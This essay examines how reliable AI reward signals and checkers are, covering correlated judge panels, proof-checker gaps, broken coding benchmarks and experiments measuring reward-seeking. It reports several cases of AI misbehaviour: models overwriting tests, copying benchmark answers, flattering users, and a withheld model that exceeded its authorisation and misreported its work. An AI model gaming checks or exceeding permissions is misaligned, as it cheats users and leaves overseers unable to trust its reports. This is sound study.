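The philosopher William Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, calls a result robust if several independent methods produce it. Scientists who use this approach also work out the conditions under which the result holds, and try to explain any method that gives a different result. A robust result is less likely to be an artefact, something produced by the method itself. A dark spot under an ordinary microscope could be dust on the lens, but dust is a poor explanation if an electron microscope shows the same spot.

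Wimsatt compares one long argument with several separate ones. An argument with 20 steps, each 99 per cent reliable, has only an 82 per cent chance of containing no mistake. But if five independent arguments each have a 20 per cent chance of failing, the chance that they all fail is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000.

The same calculation applies to a false model of the world. If it passes each test with probability 0.2, it passes ten independent tests with probability 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If a single fault makes all ten tests give the same result, the model passes them all with probability 0.2. If there is a 1 per cent chance that a common fault lets the model through every test, its overall chance of passing is slightly above 1 per cent, about 100,000 times its chance with independent tests. Adding more tests with the same weakness would hardly lower that chance.

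Whether the tests are independent makes a large difference to how confident we should be in a model that passes them. Suppose that one candidate model in a thousand is true, that a true model always passes, and that a false model passes each test one time in five. After ten independent passes, the chance that the model is true is about 99.99 per cent. If the ten tests provide only as much evidence as two independent ones, the chance is about 2.4 per cent.

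Training weakens the protection further because it tries many policies. If ten million false models each take the ten independent tests, on average about one will pass them all. But a learner may need only about fifty attempts, five per test, if it receives a separate score for each test and can change its result on one without affecting the others. Ten tests that would almost certainly expose a false model chosen without reference to them may therefore give little protection against one trained on them.

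Wimsatt warns of illusory robustness, which occurs when people wrongly assume that their methods are independent. The same problem affects theoretical models. *Derivational Robustness and Independence* points out that several models can agree on a false result because they share a false assumption.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

Panels of AI judges, for example, are less robust than they seem. Developers often ask several language models to judge an answer and accept the majority's verdict, hoping that models from different companies will make different mistakes. Gupta and Joshi report that the votes of nine leading judges amount to only about two independent votes.

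That figure comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven model families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted a judge as wrong if it disagreed with the majority of 100 people, and measured how strongly the judges' mistakes went together. The effective number of votes is

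k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. If φ is 0, nine judges are worth nine votes. If φ is 1, they are worth one. Kohli found an average of 0.391, which gives 2.18 votes. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on less than one. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.02 per cent for independent judges. The panel's majority was right on 72.0 per cent of the items, and its best single member was right on 71.8 per cent.

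Some items are hard for everybody, but this explained only a small part of the shortfall. Choosing judges from different companies did not solve the problem. In each of the three pairs with the most similar mistakes, the two judges came from different companies. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their mistakes more alike.

Other panels do somewhat better. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten openly available judges are worth 3.51 independent ones. *SynthAVE* (2026), which covers labels for online shopping, gives about 2.6 effective votes for 21 combinations of models and prompts, though that panel was more accurate than any of its members. A panel with few effective votes can still be better than a single judge, but by much less than its size suggests.

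Kohli's number of effective votes is an average over ordinary items. A policy trained against the panel could find answers that fool all nine judges, and on those answers the panel would be no more reliable than a single judge.

### What must a successful agent know?

The tests so far have checked a model's predictions. Researchers at Google DeepMind have instead proved what an agent must have learned about the world if it succeeds in enough different situations.

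Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that makes one decision to maximize its score. The decision does not affect the world, as when a doctor sorts patients by risk. In their setup, someone then changes the world and tells the agent what changed. The possible changes include forcing any variable to a chosen value and choosing at random between such changes.

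The paper proves that if the agent makes the best decision after every one of these changes, its decisions almost always determine a causal model of everything that affects the score. The model specifies which variables influence which, and with what probabilities. This holds however the agent was built or trained.

An agent's decisions can reveal a model. For example, an agent bets on whether a lamp is on, and we want to know x, the probability that the lamp lights when somebody presses its switch. We tell the agent that somebody will force the lamp off with probability q, and will otherwise press the switch. The probability that the lamp is on is then (1 − q)x, so the agent should change its bet from "on" to "off" when this falls below one half. If it changes at q = 0.375, then x must be 0.8. By offering many such mixtures, we could recover the whole causal model from the points at which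 the agent changes its bet.

If the agent scores slightly below the best possible, the recovered model is slightly wrong and may omit weak causes. Richens and Everitt also prove the reverse, that an agent with an accurate causal model has enough information to decide well after these changes.

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies agents whose actions do change the world. The world has a finite number of states, the agent can always see which one it is in, and the rules never change. Any state can be reached from any other. The agent receives goals with up to n steps. One goal might be to repair a machine through a series of actions, and another might be to either repair it that way or fetch an engineer. The agent's chance of reaching each goal must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent.

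When the agent has to choose between two goals, its first action shows which one it is more likely to reach. From enough such choices, an algorithm can estimate P, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state. The error is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

An agent that handles goals of 101 steps with δ = 0.1 must therefore model a probability of 0.5 to within about 0.07. Longer goals and fewer failures require a more accurate model. The result does not apply to agents that pursue only immediate outcomes, because an agent can choose its next action perfectly while its choices reveal nothing about these probabilities.

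Richens and colleagues tested the method in an artificial world with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the recovered models were still accurate on average.

These theorems support the idea that success across many tasks requires mostly true beliefs, but they don't show that any particular training method will produce such an agent. Richens and Everitt say that an agent cannot learn what causes what from training data that cannot reveal it. Richens and colleagues add that their theorem shows the agent's policy contains a model of the world, but not that the agent uses this model to plan.

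Both theorems also define success by what actually happens rather than by measurements of it. An agent that had tampered with every instrument could therefore get a perfect score without meeting the theorems' condition.

### How a false model can still pass

Two different models can fit the same data. Falling barometers usually come before storms, so a model in which barometers cause storms would predict the weather about as well as one in which low air pressure affects both. Moving the barometer's needle by hand would tell the models apart, because it wouldn't cause a storm. Richens and colleagues similarly note about their own theorem that an agent can reach every goal in an environment without knowing which of two simultaneous changes caused the other. The agent would need that knowledge if the environment changed.

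No experiment can distinguish some false models of the world from the true one. In Newton's physics, a universe at rest and a universe drifting steadily in one direction would look the same from inside. A learner that was wrong about which universe it was in would never make a wrong prediction because of it, so no measurement would correct the belief, but the mistake would also do no harm. The dangerous false models are those that have passed every test so far but will make wrong predictions later.

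A false model can also be wrong about something that no test measures. Richens and Everitt's result covers only variables that affect the agent's score. In one of their examples, a variable changes the spread of an outcome but not its average. If only the average affects the best decision, the agent can be wrong about that variable and still make the best decision. Similarly, Perrin's thirteen methods counted molecules but did not reveal the internal structure of atoms.

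Rare events are a more practical concern. For an event that has a 1 per cent chance of happening, the theorem allows the agent above, with its goals of 101 steps, an error of about 1.5 percentage points. The agent could therefore do well at ordinary tasks while its model treats a rare accident as impossible.

Finally, a model can be right under the conditions people have tested and wrong elsewhere. The simulators of the four-legged robot failed this way because their recordings contained no falls. Ten independent instruments would not have exposed the error if they had all recorded the same safe walking.

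### Does agreement about values count as evidence?

For values, the closest equivalent to Perrin's thirteen methods is agreement between many raters, or between people from different cultures. Suppose ten raters from ten countries all prefer an answer that comforts a grieving person to one that mocks them. The raters' agreement could have two explanations.

Raters may agree because they share a bias. They belong to the same species, may have read the same guidelines, and may like or dislike an answer for the same irrelevant reason. Raters tend to prefer answers that agree with the user, so ten of them could easily approve the same flattering mistake. Agreement between cultures has the same weakness. Many societies, some with little contact with each other, accepted slavery, and most people now think they were all wrong.

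The other explanation is that the raters have noticed something real. Mockery hurts grieving people everywhere, and each culture has had plenty of opportunity to see it. The raters may also reach the same verdict for different reasons, such as religious duty, the harm done or good manners. A mistake in one line of reasoning would not affect the others, just as a mistake about gases did not affect Rutherford's measurements.

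Agreement alone can't show which explanation is right, but Wimsatt's approach suggests how to investigate. If a particular bias might explain the agreement, we can ask people who are unlikely to have it. To judge a quarrel, for example, we can ask people with no stake in it. If people's verdicts vary with whether they benefit, self-interest is a likely explanation. The old agreement about slavery looks weak because it left out the judgement of the people who were enslaved. A verdict shared by people with opposing interests is better evidence.

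Even then, the strength of the evidence is harder to measure than it was for Perrin. His methods could have produced almost any number, while raters often choose between two answers. Ten people choosing at random would all agree about once in 512 cases, and a slight shared preference would make this much more common.

It is also harder to measure how independent the raters are. Kohli could calculate effective votes only by comparing the judges with a standard that he treated as correct. He estimates that ten human raters provide between four and six effective votes. But his standard was the majority view of 100 people, so if most people share a mistake, his method counts it as a right answer. Moral questions rarely have an answer key that everybody accepts, so it is hard to calculate how many effective votes ten cultures provide.

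Someone who doubts that moral truths exist can still treat agreement as direct evidence of what people accept now, which is useful to developers who want a system whose conduct people would accept. Shared biases still matter, because people may reject a judgement once they learn what caused it. For example, few raters who preferred a flattering answer would want a model to repeat their mistakes back to them.

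Agreement between AI judges is even weaker evidence. Kohli also had his nine models choose the better of two answers, much as raters do in RLHF. Their nine votes were again worth about two independent votes, and the best model was right more often than the panel.

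## When is checking an answer easier than finding it?

People turn to panels of judges when they have no quick way to test an answer. For some problems, checking an answer takes very little effort even when finding it is extremely hard, while for others, checking takes at least as long as finding. The difference usually depends on whether the answer comes with a short piece of evidence that settles whether it is right.

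### Factoring and certificates

Someone looking for the two primes whose product is 8,051 could divide it by 2, 3, 5 and each later prime in turn, and would succeed on the 23rd attempt, at 83. Checking the answer takes one multiplication, 83 × 97. The gap widens quickly as the numbers grow. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, describes multiplying two 1,000-digit primes and asking somebody else to recover them from the product. A computer can check the answer in a split second, but finding it is practically impossible, and the security of the internet depends on this.

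Computer scientists call evidence that lets someone check an answer a certificate, and they use certificates to define the class NP. A yes-or-no problem is in NP if every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check in a time that grows no faster than some power of the problem's length. For example, "Does N have a factor between 2 and k?" is in NP because the factor itself is the certificate. The class P contains the problems that a computer can solve within such a time without a certificate. Most experts believe, though nobody has proved, that P and NP differ, which would mean that some problems are easy to check but hard to solve.

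NP contains only problems whose answers are easy to check, so it isn't evidence that checking is easy in general. Many practical tasks, such as confirming that a program has no security holes, have no certificate because they concern every possible case. Others, such as writing a good essay, have none because there is no exact definition of a right answer.

### Is a secure website easy to check?

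In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Jason Wei (2025) claims that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how easy the task is to check. He lists five conditions that make a task easy to check: everyone agrees on what a good answer is, each check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely tracks the quality of the answer, and checks can rank answers as well as pass or fail them. People can often create these conditions in advance, for example by writing an answer key or a set of tests. Wei predicts that AI will solve every solvable task that is easy to check.

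His evidence is that AI systems have solved most proposed benchmarks, and that nearly all popular benchmarks meet the first four conditions. He adds that benchmarks failing those conditions would struggle to become popular, so this record is weak evidence about tasks that are hard to check. His list leaves out whether a model can learn to trigger the checker's errors, which mattered more than the error rate in the experiments with planted triggers.

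John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that the intuition that checking an answer is easier than finding it comes from problems in NP, where checking is easy by definition. It is trivial to write a program that eventually stops, but no procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it stops. A commenter adds that anyone can produce a number with exactly two prime factors by multiplying two primes, but someone who receives only the product would have to factor it to confirm this. The check is easy if the sender includes the primes.

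Wei points out that engineers need years to write a site like Instagram, but any layperson can quickly verify that it works. A visitor can see whether a photo uploads, but not whether a stranger could read private messages by sending the site an unusual request. One successful break-in would prove the site insecure. Proving it secure would mean ruling out every possible attack. A single text box that accepts 20 lower-case letters allows about 2 × 10²⁸ inputs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 600 billion years. A checker therefore has to think of the kinds of fault that might exist and look for those. Alperen Keles, whose writing Wei recommends, doubts that two people would come up with the same tests for the same system.

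A commenter on Wentworth's post replies that a security hole is quite easy to confirm once somebody has pointed it out. Jan Leike, an AI safety researcher, makes the same case in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. People who can't find the subtle bugs in a large program can much more easily judge whether a bug reported by a second model is real, because the report serves as a certificate. Another commenter objects that fixing reported faults one by one never gives anyone reason to trust that none remain. The second model may also miss the same faults as the first, just as Kohli's judges often made the same mistakes.

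Wei's claim applies to the features that a visitor can try out, while Wentworth's objection applies to the site's security. A model rewarded for passing tests of those features will get better at building them, but it will get no reward for fixing a security flaw that nobody thought to test for.

One way to avoid the difficulty is to refuse any answer that is hard to check. Many websites make users write in a simple format such as Markdown because it is hard to confirm that a piece of HTML is harmless. But this works only if some easily checked answer is good enough. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth traces much of his disagreement with Paul Christiano about AI to how easy checking is. His best guess is that Christiano thinks checking is generally easy, which would make it possible to delegate difficult work to AI systems.

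### What does a proof checker certify?

The strictest way to refuse hard-to-check answers is to accept only proofs that a computer can check. In the programming language Lean, people write both a mathematical statement and its proof, and a core program called the kernel checks whether the proof establishes the statement. If it does, nobody needs to trust the person or model that wrote the proof.

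The kernel can't check whether a statement means what its author intended. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so 2 − 3 = 0. Somebody thinking of ordinary subtraction might write that (a − b) + b = a for all natural numbers a and b, but this is false in Lean, since a = 2 and b = 3 give 3. Conversely, "a − b is never negative" is trivially true for Lean's natural numbers, although it is false in ordinary arithmetic.

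*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) used automatic checks to look for such faults in 13 released versions of five benchmarks that developers use to test theorem-proving models. The checks covered about 10,000 problems and produced 4,833 warnings. The software proved that something was wrong in 398 of these cases, for example by finding numbers that made the supposed theorem false. Many versions share problems, and some of the other warnings are false alarms, so these figures aren't error rates. One benchmark of 325 problems accounts for 208 of the proven faults, mostly because its files made Lean accept unproved statements as true.

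Some misstated theorems are impossible to prove, and others are too easy. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 problems with proven faults. Two models that had solved none of the faulty versions then solved 3 and 2 of the corrected ones. In another benchmark, repairing statements that were weaker than intended lowered the models' scores. Some statements are too easy because their conditions contradict each other. If a theorem begins "suppose x is greater than 3 and less than 2", any conclusion follows, because no such x exists.

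A model can expose a mistake in a formal problem statement that people have missed. Aristotle, a theorem-proving system, found a trivial proof of the formal version of Problem 124, from a list of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Until then, nobody had noticed that the formal statement was weaker than Erdős had intended.

The software around the kernel can fail too. In older versions of Lean, a bug let a proof-search command report success for a theorem that the kernel had not properly checked. At least three of the proofs claimed for the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this bug. Lean's developers have fixed it, and the Lean community has released a stricter checking tool.

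Formal proof can make a good training reward even when it lets through some wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi describe a method that translates a model's most common answer into Lean and rewards it only if a proof succeeds. About 15 per cent of the answers the method accepted were wrong, but models trained this way did about as well as models trained with true answers. One averaged 35.40 across nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56 for a model trained with true answers.

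### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results came with a Lean proof.

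OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error. According to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, the error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 others. The company says its own audit found the problems, while Infobae, citing Scientific American, credits outside experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals. A proof checker is good at catching wrong signs in an argument, as long as the formal statement is right.

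Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the proofs that have no Lean version, which are the majority. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve. The independent advisory group that OpenAI consulted has not endorsed the findings.

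Readers complained about clarity as well as correctness. A mathematician writing in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that a senior colleague found one paper so unintelligible that if he had received it as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin". The writer also asked GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, for its opinion, and it called at least one prominent result "a serious hallucination". That opinion doesn't settle whether the result is correct either, because the model had no proof checker or answer key.

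Checking these manuscripts will take people far more effort than producing them took. OpenAI estimates that the average result used as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, its paid service. In First Proof, a test of AI systems on research problems, experts needed days to vet the submissions, according to Scientific American. In the second round, six or seven of the ten problems got an essentially correct answer from at least one system, but Scientific American reports that the systems also produced a lot of rubbish that people had to sort through.

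Formal checking can be much faster than finding an answer. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to produce its proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluids, and that formalising and verifying it took another 17. People still have to check that the formal statement matches the original problem.

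### Judges without an answer key

When developers have neither a proof checker nor an answer key, they often ask another model whether an answer is right. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied how well this works as the answering model improves. They had 15 models answer questions and judge each other's answers. The questions included 2,347 mathematics problems, all with known answers that the judges did not see.

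One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68 per cent of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly weak model, but only 17 per cent of those from Qwen3-32B, a stronger one. Nearly all the judges showed the same pattern, which also appeared on questions about general knowledge and reasoning.

Suppose a model is right 60 per cent of the time and the judge accepts all its right answers. If the judge rejects 68 per cent of the wrong ones, an approved answer has an 82 per cent chance of being right. If it rejects only 17 per cent, the chance is 64 per cent, so approval is weak evidence that an answer is right. J, from the earlier theory of checkers, is then at most 0.17. A stronger model also makes fewer mistakes, so the total number of wrong answers the judge accepts need not rise.

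Zhou and colleagues suggest why the drop occurs. Weaker models often contradict themselves, which is easy to notice. A stronger model tends to make one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it. Judges also often check an answer by solving the problem themselves and comparing results, which fails when they can't solve it. On the hardest quarter of the problems, judges rejected 49.0 per cent of correct answers, compared with 0.6 per cent on the easiest quarter.

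As a judge, GPT-4o improved results only slightly more than a much smaller model did in the cases where help was most needed, when the answering model was strong or the problems were very hard. Judges were most useful with weaker models. On one set of moderately easy problems, GPT-4o's filtering reduced the gap between a smaller and a larger model from 10.3 points to 2.5.

In a small study of programs, Zhang similarly found that the best judge was far worse at spotting errors by two leading models than those by a weaker one. Zhang also cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that a judge no more accurate than the model it evaluates can at most halve the number of trusted labels evaluators need.

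None of these studies trained a model against the judge while the model's ability rose. Gupta and Joshi do report that a model scoring individual reasoning steps became less accurate as training proceeded, but they treat a similar decline in checkers with an answer key as a hypothesis. Training could make the problem worse than these figures suggest, because it also rewards answers that fool the judge, such as the empty phrases that some judges approve.

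### Experiments and forecasts as rewards

A developer can also base a reward on the outcome of an event. For example, they could ask a model for the probability of rain tomorrow, wait a day and score the forecast. Overcoming Bias' *What Info Is Verifiable?* treats tomorrow's rain as verifiable, meaning courts could enforce an insurance contract or a bet on it. Whether somebody will feel discouraged tomorrow is not verifiable in this sense.

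A common way to score a forecast p is

1 − (p − o)²,

where o is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. If the real chance of rain is q, the average score is 1 − (p − q)² − q(1 − q), which is highest when p = q. A model therefore has no reason to exaggerate or understate what it believes.

But single outcomes are noisy. If the real chance of rain is 70 per cent, a forecast of 70 per cent scores only 0.01 better on average than one of 60 per cent, and the worse forecast gets the better score on every dry day. The average lead would reach twice its standard error only after more than 300 independent questions. This noise is random, so it slows learning but gives the model nothing to exploit.

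Training a model to forecast past events gives quick rewards, but its pretraining text may contain the outcomes, in which case training rewards memory instead of forecasting. The answer to a question such as "Will the ceasefire hold until June?" depends on whoever decides what counts as a breach, and a model could learn to predict that person's announcement instead of the fighting. People may also act on a forecast. If a model predicts that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money, and the model can earn reward for a failure it helped cause.

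Laboratory experiments could serve as rewards in the same way. Suppose a model proposes molecules to block an enzyme, and a machine measures how much light the reaction gives off. A molecule that blocks the enzyme reduces the measured light, but so does a molecule that absorbs light. The model could learn to exploit this by proposing light-absorbing molecules, even though the meter works correctly. A second test that doesn't use light would expose them.

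Shared faults, such as a bad batch of enzyme, have a different effect. If all 16 attempts in a GRPO group use the same bad batch and it lowers every reading equally, the error cancels out when GRPO subtracts the group's average. If only eight use it, the training update will be biased towards the other eight, regardless of how the molecules perform.

Such rewards also arrive slowly. Wei thinks progress has been so much faster in the digital world than in the physical world because attempts can be repeated more quickly. Even a correct result covers only what the experiment measured, so showing that a molecule blocks an enzyme in a dish doesn't show that it will help patients.

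### A ranking of domains

The table ranks some tasks roughly from easiest to hardest to check. The order is a judgement, and a different version of a task could rank several places higher or lower.

| Task | How to check an answer | Time needed | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factoring a number | Multiply the factors and test that they are prime | A split second | Almost nothing |
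| Proving a formal statement | Run a proof checker | Little for the computer | A statement that doesn't say what its author meant |
| Making a program's features work | Run tests | Seconds, once somebody has written them | Cases that nobody tested |
| Forecasting tomorrow's rain | Wait and look at a rain gauge | A day | Whether the probability was right, until there are many forecasts |
| Proving a theorem in ordinary prose | Ask experts to read the proof | Days or more | Subtle gaps |
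| Finding a molecule that blocks an enzyme | Run laboratory tests | Days or weeks | Molecules that interfere with the test, and effects on patients |
| Writing a secure program | Search for holes | No natural end | Holes that nobody thought of |
| Recommending a diet | Follow many people who try it | Years | Slow or rare harms |
| Giving long-term personal advice | Compare how people's lives turn out | Decades | How one person's life would have gone otherwise |
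| Giving moral advice | Ask people and observe the effects | Minutes for an opinion | Whether the advice was right, if people's opinions are mistaken |

Experts can miss a gap in a proof for years. Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough for any flat map, stood for eleven years before somebody found the flaw.

Long-term advice is hard to check because its results come late and are difficult to interpret. Somebody who leaves a secure job at 30 on a chatbot's advice will know by 60 how things went, but not how they would have gone in the old job. Researchers could compare many people who received different advice, but by the time the results came in, the model would be decades out of date. Developers who want a reward sooner can ask raters whether the advice seems wise, but people often accept plausible wrong answers.

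Moral advice comes last because it doesn't meet Wei's first condition, that everyone agrees on what a good answer is. Parts of it can be checked. If a chatbot tells a woman that her brother would rather know about her debts, his reaction will show whether that was true. It won't show whether she owed him the truth. Someone can give an opinion on that in minutes, so the check looks fast and easy, but a developer wouldn't learn from any later event that the opinion was wrong.

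## Are faults in capability rewards noticed sooner than faults in value rewards?

People probably notice faulty rewards for skill sooner than faulty rewards for good conduct, but the difference is smaller than is usually argued. For example, developers took 18 months to find out how many problems in a leading programming benchmark were broken, but three days to start withdrawing a chatbot that flattered its users. The best evidence that faulty rewards for good conduct take longer to notice comes from models that behave well because they expect a checker to reward them for it.

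### The argument for yes

A capability reward should measure whether a model can do something, such as fix a bug. A value reward should measure whether it behaves as its developers want, for example by being honest.

A model that earns its programming reward by overwriting the tests, as Wu and Tang's Phi-4-mini did, fails as soon as somebody uses it on a project whose tests it can't change. Customers who receive broken code complain or switch to a competitor, which gives the developer a financial reason to look for the cause. Anybody who suspects the fault can confirm it by running the model's programs against independently written tests.

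Suppose a model has learned from its raters to agree with people. A user who enjoys the agreement won't see a failure to report. People in Cheng and colleagues' experiments preferred the affirming chatbot, so this fault can improve the figures a developer watches. A second group of raters would probably have the same preference, and so would a judging model trained on people's ratings. A model that has learned to hide its misconduct is even harder to catch, because it looks good in every check that relies on what it shows.

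How soon people notice a fault depends on how often use reveals it. If one use in a thousand reveals it, somebody will almost certainly have noticed after 10,000 uses. If only one use in a million does, there is a 99 per cent chance that nobody has. Popular products get so much use that people notice even rare failures, but they may never notice a fault that pleases everyone who encounters it.

The argument assumes that a capability fault makes the model worse at something people use, and that somebody runs an independent test. Some faults have lasted because one of these assumptions was wrong.

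### Broken tests that lasted

Programming benchmarks use the same kind of tests as programming rewards, though they measure finished models instead of training them. SWE-bench (2023) took its problems and tests from open-source projects. Some of the tests rejected correct fixes, so OpenAI had experienced engineers review 1,699 problems, with three engineers on each. It kept 500 and released them in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified.

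Eighteen months later, in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported that many problems were still faulty. At least six engineers had examined each of the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4 per cent of these problems. In 35.5 per cent, the tests required details of one particular solution. One test required a function name that the problem never mentioned, so many correct solutions failed. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for things that the description didn't mention.

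The 82 faulty problems make up about 16 per cent of the benchmark. If no honest solution could pass any of them, the highest honest score would be about 84 per cent. The best models had reached 80.9 per cent after gaining only 6 points in six months, and this slowdown led OpenAI to ask whether the remaining failures were caused by flaws in the benchmark.

Memorised answers had partly hidden the problem, because a model that remembers the expected solution can pass a test that rejects other correct solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its reasoning on one showed that it remembered the project's release notes. Every frontier model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details for some tasks.

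Customers had little chance of noticing these faults, because a benchmark that rejects correct programs makes models look worse than they are but doesn't make the product worse. Independent review exposed the faults only after scores had levelled off and OpenAI had organised several rounds of checking by engineers.

The audit was also poorly suited to finding errors that a learner can exploit, because it covered only problems that a model often failed. Models are more likely to pass a problem if its tests accept wrong code. Rajan's audit, which tried to fool the same benchmark's tests, was better suited to finding these errors.

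In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, less than five months after making it. The best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes two reviews of the tasks that an automatic filter had flagged. In the first, AI agents that could run the code examined the tasks and a researcher made the final judgement, classing 200 as broken. In the second, human engineers reviewed the tasks, five to each, and classed 249 as broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30 per cent of the benchmark is broken.

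The engineers identified tests that checked too little as the main fault in 9.4 per cent of all tasks, while the agents did so in only 4.1 per cent. Such tests accept incomplete fixes, so the agents were less likely than people to report the kind of fault that models can learn to exploit in training. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

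OpenAI thinks evaluation flaws are now easier to detect because stronger models can inspect tests and solutions more closely. If so, faults in capability rewards in general would be found sooner, although the engineers still found more faults than the agents did.

Errors can also last in mathematics, where each problem has a definite answer. The research institute Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, in late 2024. In June 2026 it published a corrected version that dealt with errors in 42 per cent of the problems.

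People could at least agree that a programming task was faulty once they looked at it. The engineers and agents who reviewed SWE-bench Pro sometimes disagreed about what was wrong with a task, but there was no flagged task that most engineers considered sound. People would find it harder to agree on whether a chatbot's encouragement had gone too far.

### Bad conduct that people caught quickly

In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made it praise users' plainly bad ideas. Users posted examples online, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after the release.

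OpenAI later said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, together with other changes, had weakened the reward that kept flattery in check. The update had done well in the company's usual tests and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

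The checks before release failed much as the argument predicts, because the trial relied on the approval of the people the model was flattering. But the public noticed very quickly, perhaps partly because flattery sways people less when they read it in a screenshot of somebody else's conversation. This protection works only when the flattery is extreme enough for somebody to share it. Cheng and colleagues found a milder form in eleven deployed models, and no comparable protest forced developers to withdraw them.

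OpenAI caught a later fault before release. The company cancelled a model it had planned to launch in October 2026, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization", according to Blaze Media's *OpenAI cancels its latest chatbot* (2026). She said it also fell short in how it told users about its work. In one test, the model tried to use a tool or service without proper permission, according to Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026).

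This kind of misconduct is easier to check than flattery because it leaves a record. A developer can compare a model's actions with its permissions, and the model's report with the log of those actions. Neither comparison depends on whether a rater liked the result. Some value faults can therefore be checked as easily as a failed program, if the developer keeps the log and thinks to look at it.

Origo traces the problem partly to the model's main improvement, its ability to work independently and keep going when it met an obstacle. If that is right, rewards for completing difficult tasks may have encouraged the misconduct. OpenAI may still train later models from the same base.

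We can't tell from these cases how quickly people usually catch bad conduct, because they include only misconduct that somebody caught. To find out whether many faults stay hidden, researchers have to look for them in models that seem to behave well.

### Models that behave well for the checker

Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, looked for such a fault in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026). They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the checker rewards. A reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave identically as long as the checker rewards what the developers want. They would behave differently only if they believed that it rewarded something else.

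A capable model might disbelieve a claim in its instructions or recognise it as a test, so the researchers changed the models' beliefs through training instead. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and company memos, about an imaginary world and trained models to predict the text, as in pretraining.

In early trials, the documents described the preferences of only one party, and the results were misleading. A model that learns that the checker likes a particular programming style may conclude that users like it too, and adopt the style to please them. To rule this out, the researchers set the checker against another party, such as the users or OpenAI's leadership. One copy of the model learned that the checker prefers style f and the other party prefers the opposite, and a second copy learned the reverse. The measure of reward-seeking is

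gap = (rate of f when the checker prefers f) − (rate of f when the checker prefers the opposite).

The gap is 0 for a model that ignores both parties, 1 for one that always follows the checker, and −1 for one that always follows the other party.

The team first tried the method on three models, which it had trained to please the checker, the users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. The method identified the right party in most cases, except that the user-pleasing model leaned slightly towards the checker on three of four sets of tasks. The researchers think its training had not fully overcome the original model's preference for the checker.

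They then examined four checkpoints (versions saved during training) from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. The styles were harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, the gap in the checker's favour grew during training, while the gaps between the other parties changed little. The growth was clear on two of the four main sets and uncertain on the other two.

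The researchers also tested honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to finish the work. One set of documents described a checker that rewards finishing at all costs and leaders who insist on honesty, and the other set swapped these preferences. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Model believes the checker rewards finishing | Model believes the checker rewards honesty |
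|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
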